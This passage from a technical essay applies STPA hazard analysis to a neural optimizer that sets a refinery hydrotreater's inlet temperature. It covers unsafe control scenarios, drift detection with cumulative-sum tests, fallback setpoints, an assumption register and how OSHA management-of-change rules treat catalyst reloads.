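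> Scenario 4. The model has the correct gain. A tank of cracked feed starts flowing to the reactor at 14:00, but its laboratory analysis does not arrive until 20:00. Until then, the software repeats the last result, which describes a mild feed. At 14:05, the optimizer raises the setpoint by 8.3 °C [UCA-1]. This would have brought the hottest point to exactly 400 °C on the mild feed, but the cracked feed brings it to 415 °C [H-1].

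The feedback arrives late and the controller fills the gap with a default value. The process model is wrong about the plant's state, so retraining the model would not help. A practical constraint is that, after a change of feed tank, the optimizer must not raise the inlet setpoint until it has an analysis of a sample taken after the change. This is more practical than limiting the age of laboratory results. If results arrive twice a day, each one is up to 12 hours old in normal operation, and a limit of a few hours would stop the optimizer for most of the day. The tank-change constraint would require two more inputs to the optimizer, the tank in use and the time of each sample. Engineers can test the constraint by replaying a tank change with a delayed result.

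> Scenario 5. The optimizer has correct information about the catalyst and feed, and its model has the correct gain. Its score subtracts $40 an hour for each degree above 400 °C. When the engineers chose that penalty, an extra degree at the hottest point earned $30 an hour. Prices have since risen, so an extra degree now earns $60 an hour. The optimizer correctly predicts that 404 °C will score higher than 400 °C. It raises the setpoint by 10 °C, the largest step its settings allow [UCA-1], and the hottest point reaches 404 °C [H-1].

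This is a flaw in the control algorithm, and a more accurate model would not prevent it. The constraint is that a predicted temperature above 400 °C must score lower than one of 400 °C at every price the settings screen accepts. Engineers can check this by running the search offline at the extreme prices. If the optimizer searches a learned model, they can also distinguish this scenario from the other four by the prediction in its log, which is 404 °C here and an incorrect 400 °C in the others.

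### Process model or control algorithm?

The scenarios with a stale gain could go under either of two headings. The Handbook's entry for a control algorithm that becomes inadequate over time closely matches the case of an optimizer that still uses its old weights after the reactor gets new catalyst.

The Handbook's footnote about PID controllers is the basis for calling a stale gain a process model flaw. It says that when the beliefs in the tuning numbers are wrong, the algorithm may produce unsafe commands "as a result", so the cause is the false belief rather than the algorithm that uses it. This distinction suits an optimizer that searches a learned model, because engineers can replace the model without changing the search program.

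The case for placing the flaw in the control algorithm is stronger when the controller is a policy, because a policy's weights are the rule that turns readings into commands. The appendix on scenario writing also describes the algorithm as both generating commands and keeping the controller's internal models accurate. On that reading, failing to update the model after a reload is a flaw in the algorithm, even if the result is a wrong process model.

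Senczyszyn and colleagues take a third position in RL-STPA, that analysts cannot decompose a learned policy in this way. Their method divides the policy's mission into phases instead. This avoids inventing a boundary inside the network, but it leads to constraints on the conditions in which the policy may operate, such as a maximum wind speed for a drone, and these don't show engineers what to repair.

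Whether the heading matters depends on the design:

| Design | Constraint from a process model flaw | Constraint from a control algorithm flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned model searched at each cycle** | After a reload, the model's gain must not be more than 0.5 below the measured gain | The hottest point must stay at or below 400 °C for any true gain from 1.5 to 3 |
| **Policy trained in a simulator** | The simulator's gain must not be more than 0.5 below the measured gain | The policy must keep the hottest point at or below 400 °C in independent simulators with gains from 1.5 to 3 |
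| **Policy alone** | No separate gain to check, so engineers have to test the policy's behavior | The same behavioral test |

For the searched model, the first constraint requires a step test and perhaps retraining. Engineers could meet the second without changing the model, by limiting moves to 2 °C and aiming for 397 °C instead of 400 °C. The 3 °C margin covers the largest overshoot at a true gain of 3 and costs $180 an hour, or $60 for each degree. The refinery probably needs both constraints for a while after the reactor restarts, because nobody will have measured the new gain yet.

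The process model heading can be misleading for a policy trained in a simulator, because a corrected simulator would pass the test even if the old policy were still running the heater. The constraint therefore has to apply to the policy that writes the setpoint.

A workable rule is to use the process model heading when analysts can state the false belief as a sentence that a measurement could contradict, such as "each degree at the inlet adds 1.5 °C at the hottest point". If every belief they can identify is true and the command is still unsafe, the control algorithm is the better heading. If they can't isolate any belief in the policy, they should record the uncertainty and test the policy's behavior.

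### Putting training and developers in the diagram

The retraining scenario does not fit the Handbook's causes well because the error occurred before the optimizer used the new model. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that a diagram showing only the system in operation misses such errors. They surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components and found that only two modeled development as well as operation.

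Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds the stages of data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment to the control diagram, with the developers as controllers. It also divides the network into layers and treats each layer as a component with its own commands. Qi and colleagues demonstrate it on a car's automatic emergency brake that uses deep Q-learning. The unsafe control actions they list for the developers include "incomplete reward function design" and "wrong hyperparameter setting". (A hyperparameter is a setting that the developers choose before training.) For the network itself, they list a convolutional layer whose window is too large to extract enough information.

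The first direction is helpful for the hydrotreater. If the vendor's engineers appear in the diagram as a controller, installing a model becomes one of their commands, and the analysts can write another UCA:

> UCA-2: The vendor's engineers install a retrained model while its gain is more than 0.5 below the reactor's gain. [H-1]

The engineers believe the new model is good because it scored well on held-out records. They have no feedback about the reactor's gain because nobody ran a step test. This is the Handbook's fourth cause, feedback that does not exist. The constraint is the same as before, but someone is now responsible for it.

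The larger diagram can also include changes the refinery doesn't control. Leveson and Thomas warn that outsiders can update the software on some aircraft over the internet without involving the pilot or even the airline's maintenance staff. A vendor with remote access could replace an optimizer's weights in the same way. A further constraint would require the refinery to approve new weights before they take effect.

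The division into layers is less convincing. Qi and colleagues name four parts for an unsafe control action, including the context, but these entries have no context. An oversized window in a convolutional layer, for example, is a property of the design and doesn't describe the situation on the road. Nor can an engineer tell from "wrong hyperparameter setting" which setting would be right. The requirements that Qi and colleagues propose, such as balancing exploration with exploitation and replaying past experience, are reasonable training practices, but they have no pass or fail threshold. Starting from individual layers also comes close to listing every possible flaw and asking whether it could cause harm, a search that Leveson and Thomas call "hopeless for complex systems".

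Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA's hazard identification as comprehensive and ordinary STPA's as partial. However, they were rating their own method against an earlier STPA whose diagram showed only sensors, a controller and actuators. A larger diagram contains more commands, so it will almost inevitably produce more entries. They also rate DeepSTPA's cost and difficulty as high and STPA's as low. For a plant optimizer, it is probably worth adding the developers to the diagram and leaving out the network's layers unless a probe or step test points to a particular part of the network.

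### Thomas's four classes of scenario

Thomas redesigned the fourth step of STPA after users complained that it felt ad hoc compared with the strict wording of unsafe control actions. In the new procedure, analysts derive four broad scenarios from each UCA by filling in fixed sentence patterns. For the hydrotreater's UCA-1, they would look like this:

| Class | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Unsafe controller behavior** | An input correctly indicates the context, but the controller gives the unsafe command | The reload date is correct, but the optimizer raises the setpoint by 13.3 °C |
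| **2. Unsafe feedback** | The context is true, but the inputs do not adequately indicate it | The catalyst is fresh, and no input identifies it |
| **3. Unsafe control path** | The controller does not give the unsafe command, but the process receives it | A setpoint from before the shutdown takes effect when operators return the heater to automatic control |
| **4. Unsafe process behavior** | The process does not receive the command, but behaves as if it had | The setpoint stays the same, but the fuel valve sticks open and the inlet heats up |

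The last two classes involve no error in the optimizer's process model, so an analysis focused on the neural network could easily overlook them. Leveson and Thomas describe a fatal accident caused by a delayed command on a military aircraft. A maintenance worker had set a mechanical interlock to keep a bomb bay door open while he was in its path. People in the cockpit commanded the door to close, but it did not move. Several hours later, the worker released the interlock, and the door closed and killed him.

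Analysts following Thomas look for solutions before they investigate causes. A DCS clamp on large moves would address the first class whatever caused the optimizer's command, so engineers can design it without understanding the network. The analysts then refine each broad scenario. They can ask the plant's experts how it could happen, with and without a component failure. Thomas says this took less than 15 minutes on one real project. A more rigorous option is to go through a generic controller part by part: its responsibilities, its decision rule, its process model, the way it updates that model, its operating mode and its other inputs.

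In this order, analysts first ask whether an input correctly indicates fresh catalyst, which they can answer without looking inside the network. If one does, the process model and the decision rule are two prompts within the same class, so analysts who disagree about which one contains the stale gain will still find the scenario.

The missing catalyst input belongs to the second class. The ignored input, the wrong gain from retraining and the poorly chosen penalty belong to the first, provided the reload date reaches the optimizer. The late feed analysis involves both classes. The optimizer has correct information about the catalyst but receives an outdated input about the feed, and outdated inputs are one of Thomas's prompts for the first class. Under his stopping rule, the first-class scenario ends at the controller's boundary, so the reason the result was late belongs to the second class.

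Analysts need to apply "adequately indicate" carefully when the controller is a neural network, because the temperature rise across the bed contains some information about the catalyst's activity even if no input identifies the catalyst. They can use the earlier test for indistinguishable conditions. If fresh and old catalyst can produce identical input windows, the feedback is inadequate. If the windows always differ enough for another model to tell the catalysts apart reliably, the fault is in how the network uses its inputs.

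Thomas also lists ways in which a controller can update its process model wrongly. An earlier version, which Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, presented as a tutorial, pairs each of them with a matching fault in the feedback. The list suits beliefs about state, which change with every reading. It also works for beliefs about dynamics if analysts treat retraining as the update:

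| Flaw in the update | State belief | Dynamics belief |
|---|---|---|
| **No update, or the initial value remains** | Nobody resets the day counter after the reload | The optimizer restarts with the old weights |
| **Incorrect update** | A thermometer reads 10 °C low | Retraining on closed-loop records gives the wrong gain |
| **Late update** | The feed analysis arrives after the feed | Engineers install the new model three weeks after the restart |
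| **Updating stops too soon** | A soft sensor freezes during a feed change | Retraining ends before the first cracked feed arrives |
| **Updating continues too long** | A bias update keeps correcting for a disturbance that has passed | Continuous learning carries on through a sensor fault |

The right-hand column covers what the Handbook's four causes leave out. An analyst who worked through it for the hydrotreater would have to consider the weights as well as the instruments.

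Thomas lists 14 example projects and theses, from spacecraft to Google's software, and reports that in every application the procedure found critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. He doesn't say how many, though, and a second analysis by any method might find something the first one missed. He acknowledges that the procedure has more rules, takes longer to teach and may or may not take longer to perform.

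### Published analyses of learned controllers

Hobbs and colleagues' analysis of a neural autopilot is the most directly useful example for a plant optimizer. They analyzed a hypothetical flight test before anyone had built the system, so the results could still shape its design. Because the network is opaque, they largely put protection outside it. A separate *run-time assurance* system checks each command from the network and changes any that would break a safety condition. A human safety pilot can take over at any time, and the test aircraft has its own automatic trips that turn off the experimental controls.

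The run-time assurance system works as a filter. At each moment it solves a small optimization problem:

minimize ‖u − u_desired‖², subject to every safety condition holding for u,

where u_desired is the network's command and u is the command that the aircraft receives. If the network's command is safe, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest safe one. The conditions become stricter as the aircraft approaches a boundary.

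A simple condition of this type for the hydrotreater would be

gain × increase at the inlet ≤ fraction × (400 °C − hottest point).

With a gain of 3, a fraction of 0.3 and the hottest point at 380 °C, the filter would reduce a requested increase of 13.3 °C to 2 °C. But the condition contains a gain, so the filter has its own dynamics belief, just as the aircraft's filter uses equations for how the aircraft responds to commands. If the refinery's engineers copied the gain of 1.5 from the optimizer and set the fraction to 1, the filter would allow the full 13.3 °C. The analysts should therefore write scenarios for the filter too, and require its gain to come from a source other than the optimizer's training data.

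*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three systems: a linear regression that warns doctors in the Netherlands about sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system in Canada that chooses insulin doses for people with diabetes, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. The paper concludes that the main concepts and steps of STPA apply to all three, with "targeted adaptations" for problems such as opaque models and complex outputs. It sets out those adaptations in a guideline called PHASE.

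The insulin system is the most like the hydrotreater. It gives doses without a human in the loop, and the gain, which is how much a unit of insulin lowers blood sugar, differs between patients. The study supports the view that analysts can use STPA's steps on such a controller, but Rismani and colleagues did the analyses themselves and reflected on the experience, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with independent analysts.

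They also chose cases where they could work closely with the developers. For the insulin system, one of them met two reinforcement learning researchers every month for eight months. A refinery that buys a proprietary optimizer may not get that kind of access unless its contract provides for it. Without that access, the analysts could struggle to explain why a network ignores an input or how engineers selected its training records.

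None of these analyses covers a learned optimizer in a process plant. The 31 papers surveyed by Qi and colleagues are mainly about road vehicles, ships, drones and robots, and none is about a refinery or chemical plant. Qi and colleagues also cite work that adapts STPA to process hazards and industrial control systems, but not as part of their survey of learned systems. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "machine learning", so they could have missed a plant study that used process control terms instead. The newest papers in the survey date from 2023, and a plant study may have appeared since.

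## How can a plant notice that the model no longer holds?

The constraints in the hydrotreater's causal scenarios depend on numbers, such as a gain of at most 3 on fresh catalyst, that can stop being true long after the analysts finish. Some changes show up only in the plant's measurements. Others, such as a catalyst reload, are on the maintenance schedule months in advance, but someone still has to recognize that they affect the optimizer.

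### Adding up prediction errors

The most direct sign of a bad model is the prediction error, the measured value minus the predicted one. An error of 12 °C at the hottest point is obvious, but a steady error of 0.5 °C is hard to see when the readings already scatter by that much.

Engineers can detect small, persistent errors with a *cumulative-sum test* (CUSUM), which comes from factory quality control. After each reading, the software calculates

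new sum = max(0, old sum + prediction error − k)

and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a level h. The allowance k is usually half the smallest error worth detecting. With k = 0.25 °C, errors of 0.7, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6 °C take the sum to 0.45, 0.30, 0.95 and 1.30 °C. If the errors average zero, the allowance keeps pulling the sum back down. This version detects a bed that is hotter than predicted, and a second sum with the sign of the error reversed would detect a cooler one.

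A higher h gives fewer false alarms but a slower response. Suppose the software takes one reading a minute, the errors normally scatter by 0.5 °C, and the model begins to predict 0.5 °C too low. A standard approximation gives these averages:

| Alarm level h | Delay before the alarm | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 °C | 10 minutes | 16 hours |
| 4 °C | 16 minutes | 13 days |
| 5 °C | 20 minutes | 98 days |
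| 6 °C | 24 minutes | 2 years |

A simpler alarm that reacts to any single error above 1.5 °C would take 44 minutes on average to detect the change and still give a false alarm about every 12 hours. The approximation treats each error as independent of the last, but real errors persist from minute to minute, so false alarms would be more frequent. Engineers should therefore choose h by running the test over past records.

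A plant with 25 controlled variables, like the distillation columns that oPRO.ai's optimizer runs, needs 25 of these sums. With h at 5 °C, together they would raise a false alarm about every four days. If the model failed twice a year, only about 2% of the alarms would be genuine. Raising h to 6 °C reduces false alarms to about one a month and adds four minutes to the delay.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) asks plant owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. The US cybersecurity agency published the guidance with partner agencies, some of them from six other countries. It warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error.

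### Errors that a bias update hides

The test has to use the model's uncorrected predictions. Suppose the stale optimizer is running on fresh catalyst and makes one move of at most 2 °C every five minutes, and the reactor settles at once. The model predicts that the first move will heat the hottest point by 3 °C, but the actual rise is 4.8 °C, an error of 1.8 °C. The uncorrected predictions stay wrong by this amount, so the sum grows by 1.55 °C a minute and passes 5 °C on the fourth reading, just before the next move.

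If the software applies a bias update after every reading, the 1.8 °C error appears only once. The sum rises to 1.55 °C and falls to 0.55 °C before the next move. After four moves, the hottest point is at 399.2 °C and the sum has never exceeded 3.2 °C, so there is no alarm.

An LSTM that reads recent measurements partly corrects the level of its forecasts, which can hide errors in the model. Engineers should therefore store the forecast made before each control move and compare it with how the reactor responded.

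Uncorrected errors have a drawback too, because they show that a prediction was wrong but not why. A reactive feed that heats the bed by 3 °C sets off the same alarm within two readings, even if the model's gain is right, so the engineers still have to find the cause.

This example also depends on the cap on moves. Without it, the optimizer's first move takes the hottest point to 412 °C before there is any error to detect.

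### Small moves reveal little about the gain

A wrong gain causes an error only when the optimizer moves something:

error = (true gain − model's gain) × move.

If the inlet temperature varies by 0.1 °C, a gain that is 0.9 too low produces errors of about 0.09 °C, well below the noise. When the plant runs smoothly, the model can therefore predict very well for weeks even though its gain is wrong. At this level of variation, engineers would need almost five hours of independent readings to detect the gain error at three times its standard error. If the inlet varied by 1 °C, they would need about three readings.

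The existing controls also bias the result. In the retraining scenario, the true gain was 2.4, but the operators' reactions to the feed made it appear to be 1.52 in the records. An engineer might look for the stale model's gain error by fitting a line to its prediction errors against the inlet temperature. The model's gain is 1.5, so the slope should be 0.9, but on those records it is 0.02 and the model looks nearly perfect. A correct model would give a slope of −0.88 and look badly wrong.

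### Finding the wrong relation

This problem is already known in *model predictive control* (MPC), an established form of supervisory control that plans its moves with a usually linear model of the plant. An MPC system with 10 manipulated and 25 controlled variables can have up to 250 separate relations, and retesting them all takes a long time. *Detection of Model-Plant Mismatch in MPC Applications* (Badwe, Gudi and colleagues, 2009) proposes using partial correlations to find the relations that need repair.

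Suppose the hydrotreater's optimizer usually cuts the hydrogen flow when it raises the inlet temperature, so the two have a correlation of −0.8. If only the model's gain for inlet temperature is wrong, the prediction errors still correlate with both variables. A partial correlation removes the part of the errors and of one variable that the other variable can explain, then correlates what is left.

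| | Inlet temperature | Hydrogen flow |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correlation with the error | 0.60 | −0.48 |
| Partial correlation with the error | 0.41 | 0 |

The analysis correctly points to the inlet. It needs data with setpoint changes or test moves that are unrelated to disturbances, for the same reason the fitted line does.

A neural model has no single gain to check, so engineers can compare the plant's actual response to each move with the predicted one. The ratio of actual to predicted response should be close to 1, and for the stale hydrotreater model it would be 2.4 ÷ 1.5 = 1.6. A policy doesn't predict the plant's response, so the refinery would have to run a simulator alongside it as a reference.

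A plant can also estimate a simple model from each new week of records and check whether the estimate leaves its usual range. The estimates may all be biased, but a sudden change in them still means that something has changed, possibly the reactor, the feed or the way operators run the unit.

### Small test moves

Regular test moves give the refinery better data. The engineers could lower the inlet temperature by 0.5 °C and compare the hour of readings before the move with the hour after. With independent noise of 0.5 °C, this would measure the gain to within about 0.18, which is enough to distinguish 1.5 from 2.4. When disturbances last for hours, the engineers need to repeat the move on a random schedule so the disturbances average out.

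A downward move is safer near the limit. It cools the hottest point by about 1.2 °C on fresh catalyst, which costs roughly $72 for the hour at the earlier figure of $60 per degree. It can miss a larger gain at higher temperatures.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can raise an alarm before the optimizer moves anything. It checks whether the live measurements occur in combinations that the network saw in training. For two readings, a common measure is

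distance² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²),

where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which the readings differ from their averages, and ρ is their correlation.

Suppose the inlet and peak temperatures have a correlation of 0.9 in the old records. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 2.4. If the inlet is 1.5 below and the peak 1.5 above, as could happen in a restart on fresh catalyst, the squared distance is 45.

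A threshold of 9.2 would flag 1% of normal readings, or about 14 a day at one reading a minute. Engineers could raise the threshold or require several unusual readings in a row. The detector would still miss a change that leaves the readings looking familiar, and it would flag new but harmless combinations of values.

### What to do after an alarm

The refinery has to decide in advance what an alarm will do. For the hydrotreater, the main options are:

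| Response | Gain too low (1.5 instead of 2.4) | Gain with the wrong sign | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moves of at most 2 °C** | Overshoot of at most 1.8 °C | The optimizer still heats an overheated bed, only more slowly | Requires the right sign |
| **Inlet setpoint may fall but not rise** | No overshoot from the inlet | The optimizer can't heat the bed through the inlet | The product may contain too much sulfur |
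| **Advice only** | Operators have to spot the excessive move | Operators have to spot the wrong direction | Up to 288 recommendations a day |
| **Fixed setpoints** | The optimizer makes no moves | The optimizer makes no moves | No adjustment when the feed changes |

Smaller moves are reasonable when a test has confirmed the gain's sign and roughly how large it could be. Limiting the optimizer to giving advice keeps people in charge, but operators who receive a recommendation every five minutes may start to accept the recommendations automatically. They may also judge the advice using an outdated mental model of the reactor. After an unexplained alarm, allowing the optimizer only to lower the setpoint is a good temporary measure, because it prevents the optimizer from overheating the bed through the inlet even if its estimate of the gain is wrong.

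Fixed setpoints are the safest choice after a known catalyst change, provided the engineers choose new ones. The last setpoint for the old catalyst was an inlet temperature of 348 °C. Fresh catalyst restarts at 330 °C with a peak of 380 °C, so keeping the old setpoint would raise the peak to 423 °C. In this example, a cracked feed can add 15 °C to the peak, so a fallback setpoint should leave that much room. An inlet of 332 °C would give a peak of about 385 °C on the mild feed.

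The fallback also has to cover every variable the optimizer was moving. If the optimizer has cut the hydrogen flow and is about to lower the inlet temperature, switching it off between the two steps leaves too little hydrogen for the inlet temperature. STPA analysts should treat the switch to fixed setpoints as another control action, which the monitoring software can issue too late or in the wrong order.

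CISA advises owners to limit AI's direct control of a plant without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also calls for failsafe mechanisms that return the process to traditional automation or manual operation, and for thresholds that trigger the return. CISA adds that the plant's operator should control when the vendor's AI features are on or off.

It also lists model drift as a risk and notes that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance. It recommends safe operating bounds that detect drift, but gives no numerical thresholds and no way to detect a wrong gain. Its worked example of monitoring is a maintenance system that can only read plant data. The advice to keep updating models with new data also needs care, as in the retraining scenario.

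### A register of assumptions

The refinery can prepare for known changes before anything goes wrong. Leveson and Thomas devote a chapter of the Handbook to *assumption-based leading indicators*, which are warning signs that an assumption behind a safe design has failed or is weakening. The idea comes from planning methods that RAND developed for the US Army in the late 1980s.

In one of their examples, a chemical company determined in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert and therefore could not contribute to an accident. Over the years, the catalyst's composition and manufacture changed, and explosions related to it occurred at two of the company's plants. The engineers who designed a new plant still assumed that the catalyst was inert, and that plant later had a serious accident too. The first explosion should have led somebody to check the assumption.

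Leveson and Thomas distinguish *shaping actions*, which keep an assumption true, from *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. An interlock that keeps the optimizer off until someone confirms the reload date is a shaping action. A fixed fallback setpoint is a hedging action. They also use *signposts*, events or dates that trigger a check, so that nobody has to check every assumption continuously.

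Each entry in the register should record the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it fails. A register for the hydrotreater could begin like this:

| Assumption | Event that breaks it | Check | Owner | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model was tested on the catalyst now in the reactor | Reload or replacement of part of the bed | Compare the loading record with the model's test record before every restart | Process engineer | Keep fixed setpoints until a step test |
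| The model's gain is at most 0.5 below the reactor's | New catalyst, new feed or retraining | Downward step test after each event and once a month | Control engineer | Block increases in the inlet setpoint |
| The feed analysis describes the tank in use | Tank change | Compare the sample time with the time of the change | Shift supervisor | Block increases until a new result arrives |
| The thermometers cover the hottest part of the bed | Uneven flow after loading | Compare thermometers at the same height during the restart | Reactor specialist | Lower the optimizer's temperature limit |
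| The exchanger bypass is closed | Maintenance | Inspect the valve before restart | Maintenance supervisor | Close it or restrict the optimizer |
| The installed weights are the approved ones | Remote update by the vendor | Compare the file's fingerprint each day | Control systems engineer | Restore the approved file |

Leveson and Thomas advise organizations to write the action plan before an indicator appears, because people tend to play down warnings that conflict with other goals. At a restart, for example, a failed step test delays managers who want to process the waiting feed. The Handbook suggests that an independent group may have to be responsible for monitoring and action. Under the register, the process engineer should therefore report the test result to someone who isn't responsible for production.

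Recording the assumptions need not take much work. A Handbook author, working alone in spare time, wrote a specification of an aircraft collision avoidance system, including its safety assumptions, in a few months. But a check protects the plant only against the failure of assumptions that somebody wrote down.

### Changes that the law exempts

US refineries already have a formal review for changes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces, sets out *management of change* (MOC) in section 1910.119(l). As of August 2026, it requires written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect a covered process. Before a change, the employer must address:

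- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
- any modifications to operating procedures
- the time it needs
- who must authorize it

Affected workers must receive information and training before the process starts up.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. As of June 2026, the matching rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), contains the same requirements and exemption. The EPA rule's definition of a petroleum refining unit explicitly includes catalytic hydrotreating.

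The exemption makes sense for a bolt or a valve, because the design calculations still apply after the replacement. But the optimizer learned from the worn equipment, and a fresh load of the same catalyst returns the reactor to its design condition, which the training records may not include. The refinery can skip the MOC review without breaking the rule, and restart with a gain of 1.5 in the optimizer's model when the reactor's actual gain is 2.4.

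Replacing a heat exchanger's fouled tube bundle with an identical clean one can cause the same problem. Suppose the old bundle warmed the feed to 280 °C and the new one warms it to 300 °C. The heater now adds 40 °C instead of 60 °C to reach 340 °C. The optimizer's fuel predictions are therefore too high, and cutting all the fuel cools the inlet by 40 °C instead of the 60 °C in the records.

A nonmandatory appendix to the OSHA rule lists "change in catalyst" and changes in raw materials among the changes that MOC covers. Switching to a different type of catalyst clearly qualifies. A new load of the same type is harder to classify, because the appendix repeats the exemption for replacements in kind. The appendix also lists "computer program revisions". It doesn't mention learned models, but retrained weights can change the optimizer's setpoints as much as new code can, so a refinery should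 review them the same way.

An optimizer that updates its weights after every measurement could not go through a review each time. Under the appendix, operators may adjust the process freely within established limits, but operation outside those limits requires an MOC review. A refinery could similarly approve a range of gains for the optimizer, such as 1.9 to 3 on fresh catalyst, and require a review when an update leaves the range.

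Other parts of the OSHA rule help only partly. The employer must perform a pre-startup safety review of a modified facility if the modification changes the process safety information, but loading an identical catalyst may not change it. A team must revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five years, and a refinery might change its catalyst twice in that time. The most useful requirement is probably the one for written startup procedures after a turnaround (a scheduled maintenance shutdown). The refinery can include the optimizer's step test in those procedures, so that the test applies even without an MOC review.

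The register can also fill the gap if planners consult it for every work order, including replacements in kind. A replacement would count as "in kind" for the optimizer only after a test showed that the relations in its model still held.

### Can a list made in advance keep up?

Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that STPA relies too heavily on what analysts can foresee. Adaptive systems change while they run, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so analysts can't list every unsafe control action. Harel proposes an extension, system-theoretic process design (STPD), in which engineers would define a limited number of operating scenarios. While the system runs, software would check that every controller is working in the same scenario. If the software couldn't identify the scenario with confidence, the system would enter a safe mode that permits only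 conservative actions.

One of Harel's examples is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. Someone replaced the battery in a GPS unit, which reset the unit and changed the stored target position to the unit's own coordinates. Even a replacement in kind as simple as a new battery made the stored target differ from the one the users had in mind.

The hydrotreater could have a similar mismatch. After a reload, the operators follow the restart procedure while the optimizer continues as if it were still the last week of the old run. Under Harel's scheme, the plant would have an explicit restart scenario, and normal operation would stay suspended until the operators, the DCS and the optimizer had all confirmed the switch to it.

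The objection is fair against an STPA report that nobody opens after the plant starts up, but less convincing against the method in the Handbook, which turns the assumptions behind the scenarios into things to check during operation. Leveson and Thomas also want organizations to revisit the list of checks periodically and, when something bad happens, to investigate why no indicator gave a warning. Writing a UCA also doesn't require listing every state. The UCA about large setpoint increases on fresh catalyst covers them whatever their cause, including causes nobody has thought of.

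STPD also requires someone to define the scenarios in advance and describe normal operation in each. A runtime check can't distinguish two conditions that produce identical readings. Harel acknowledges that success depends on the quality of these definitions, that the framework doesn't solve the problem of defective sensors, and that the theory still needs formalization and empirical validation.

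Leveson and Thomas suggest using audits and surveys as well as automatically collected data, but an optimizer that writes a setpoint every five minutes can overheat the bed long before the next audit. The fast checks therefore have to run in software. If the software can't confirm which catalyst and feed are in the reactor, it should follow Harel's safe mode by default and prevent the optimizer from raising the inlet temperature.
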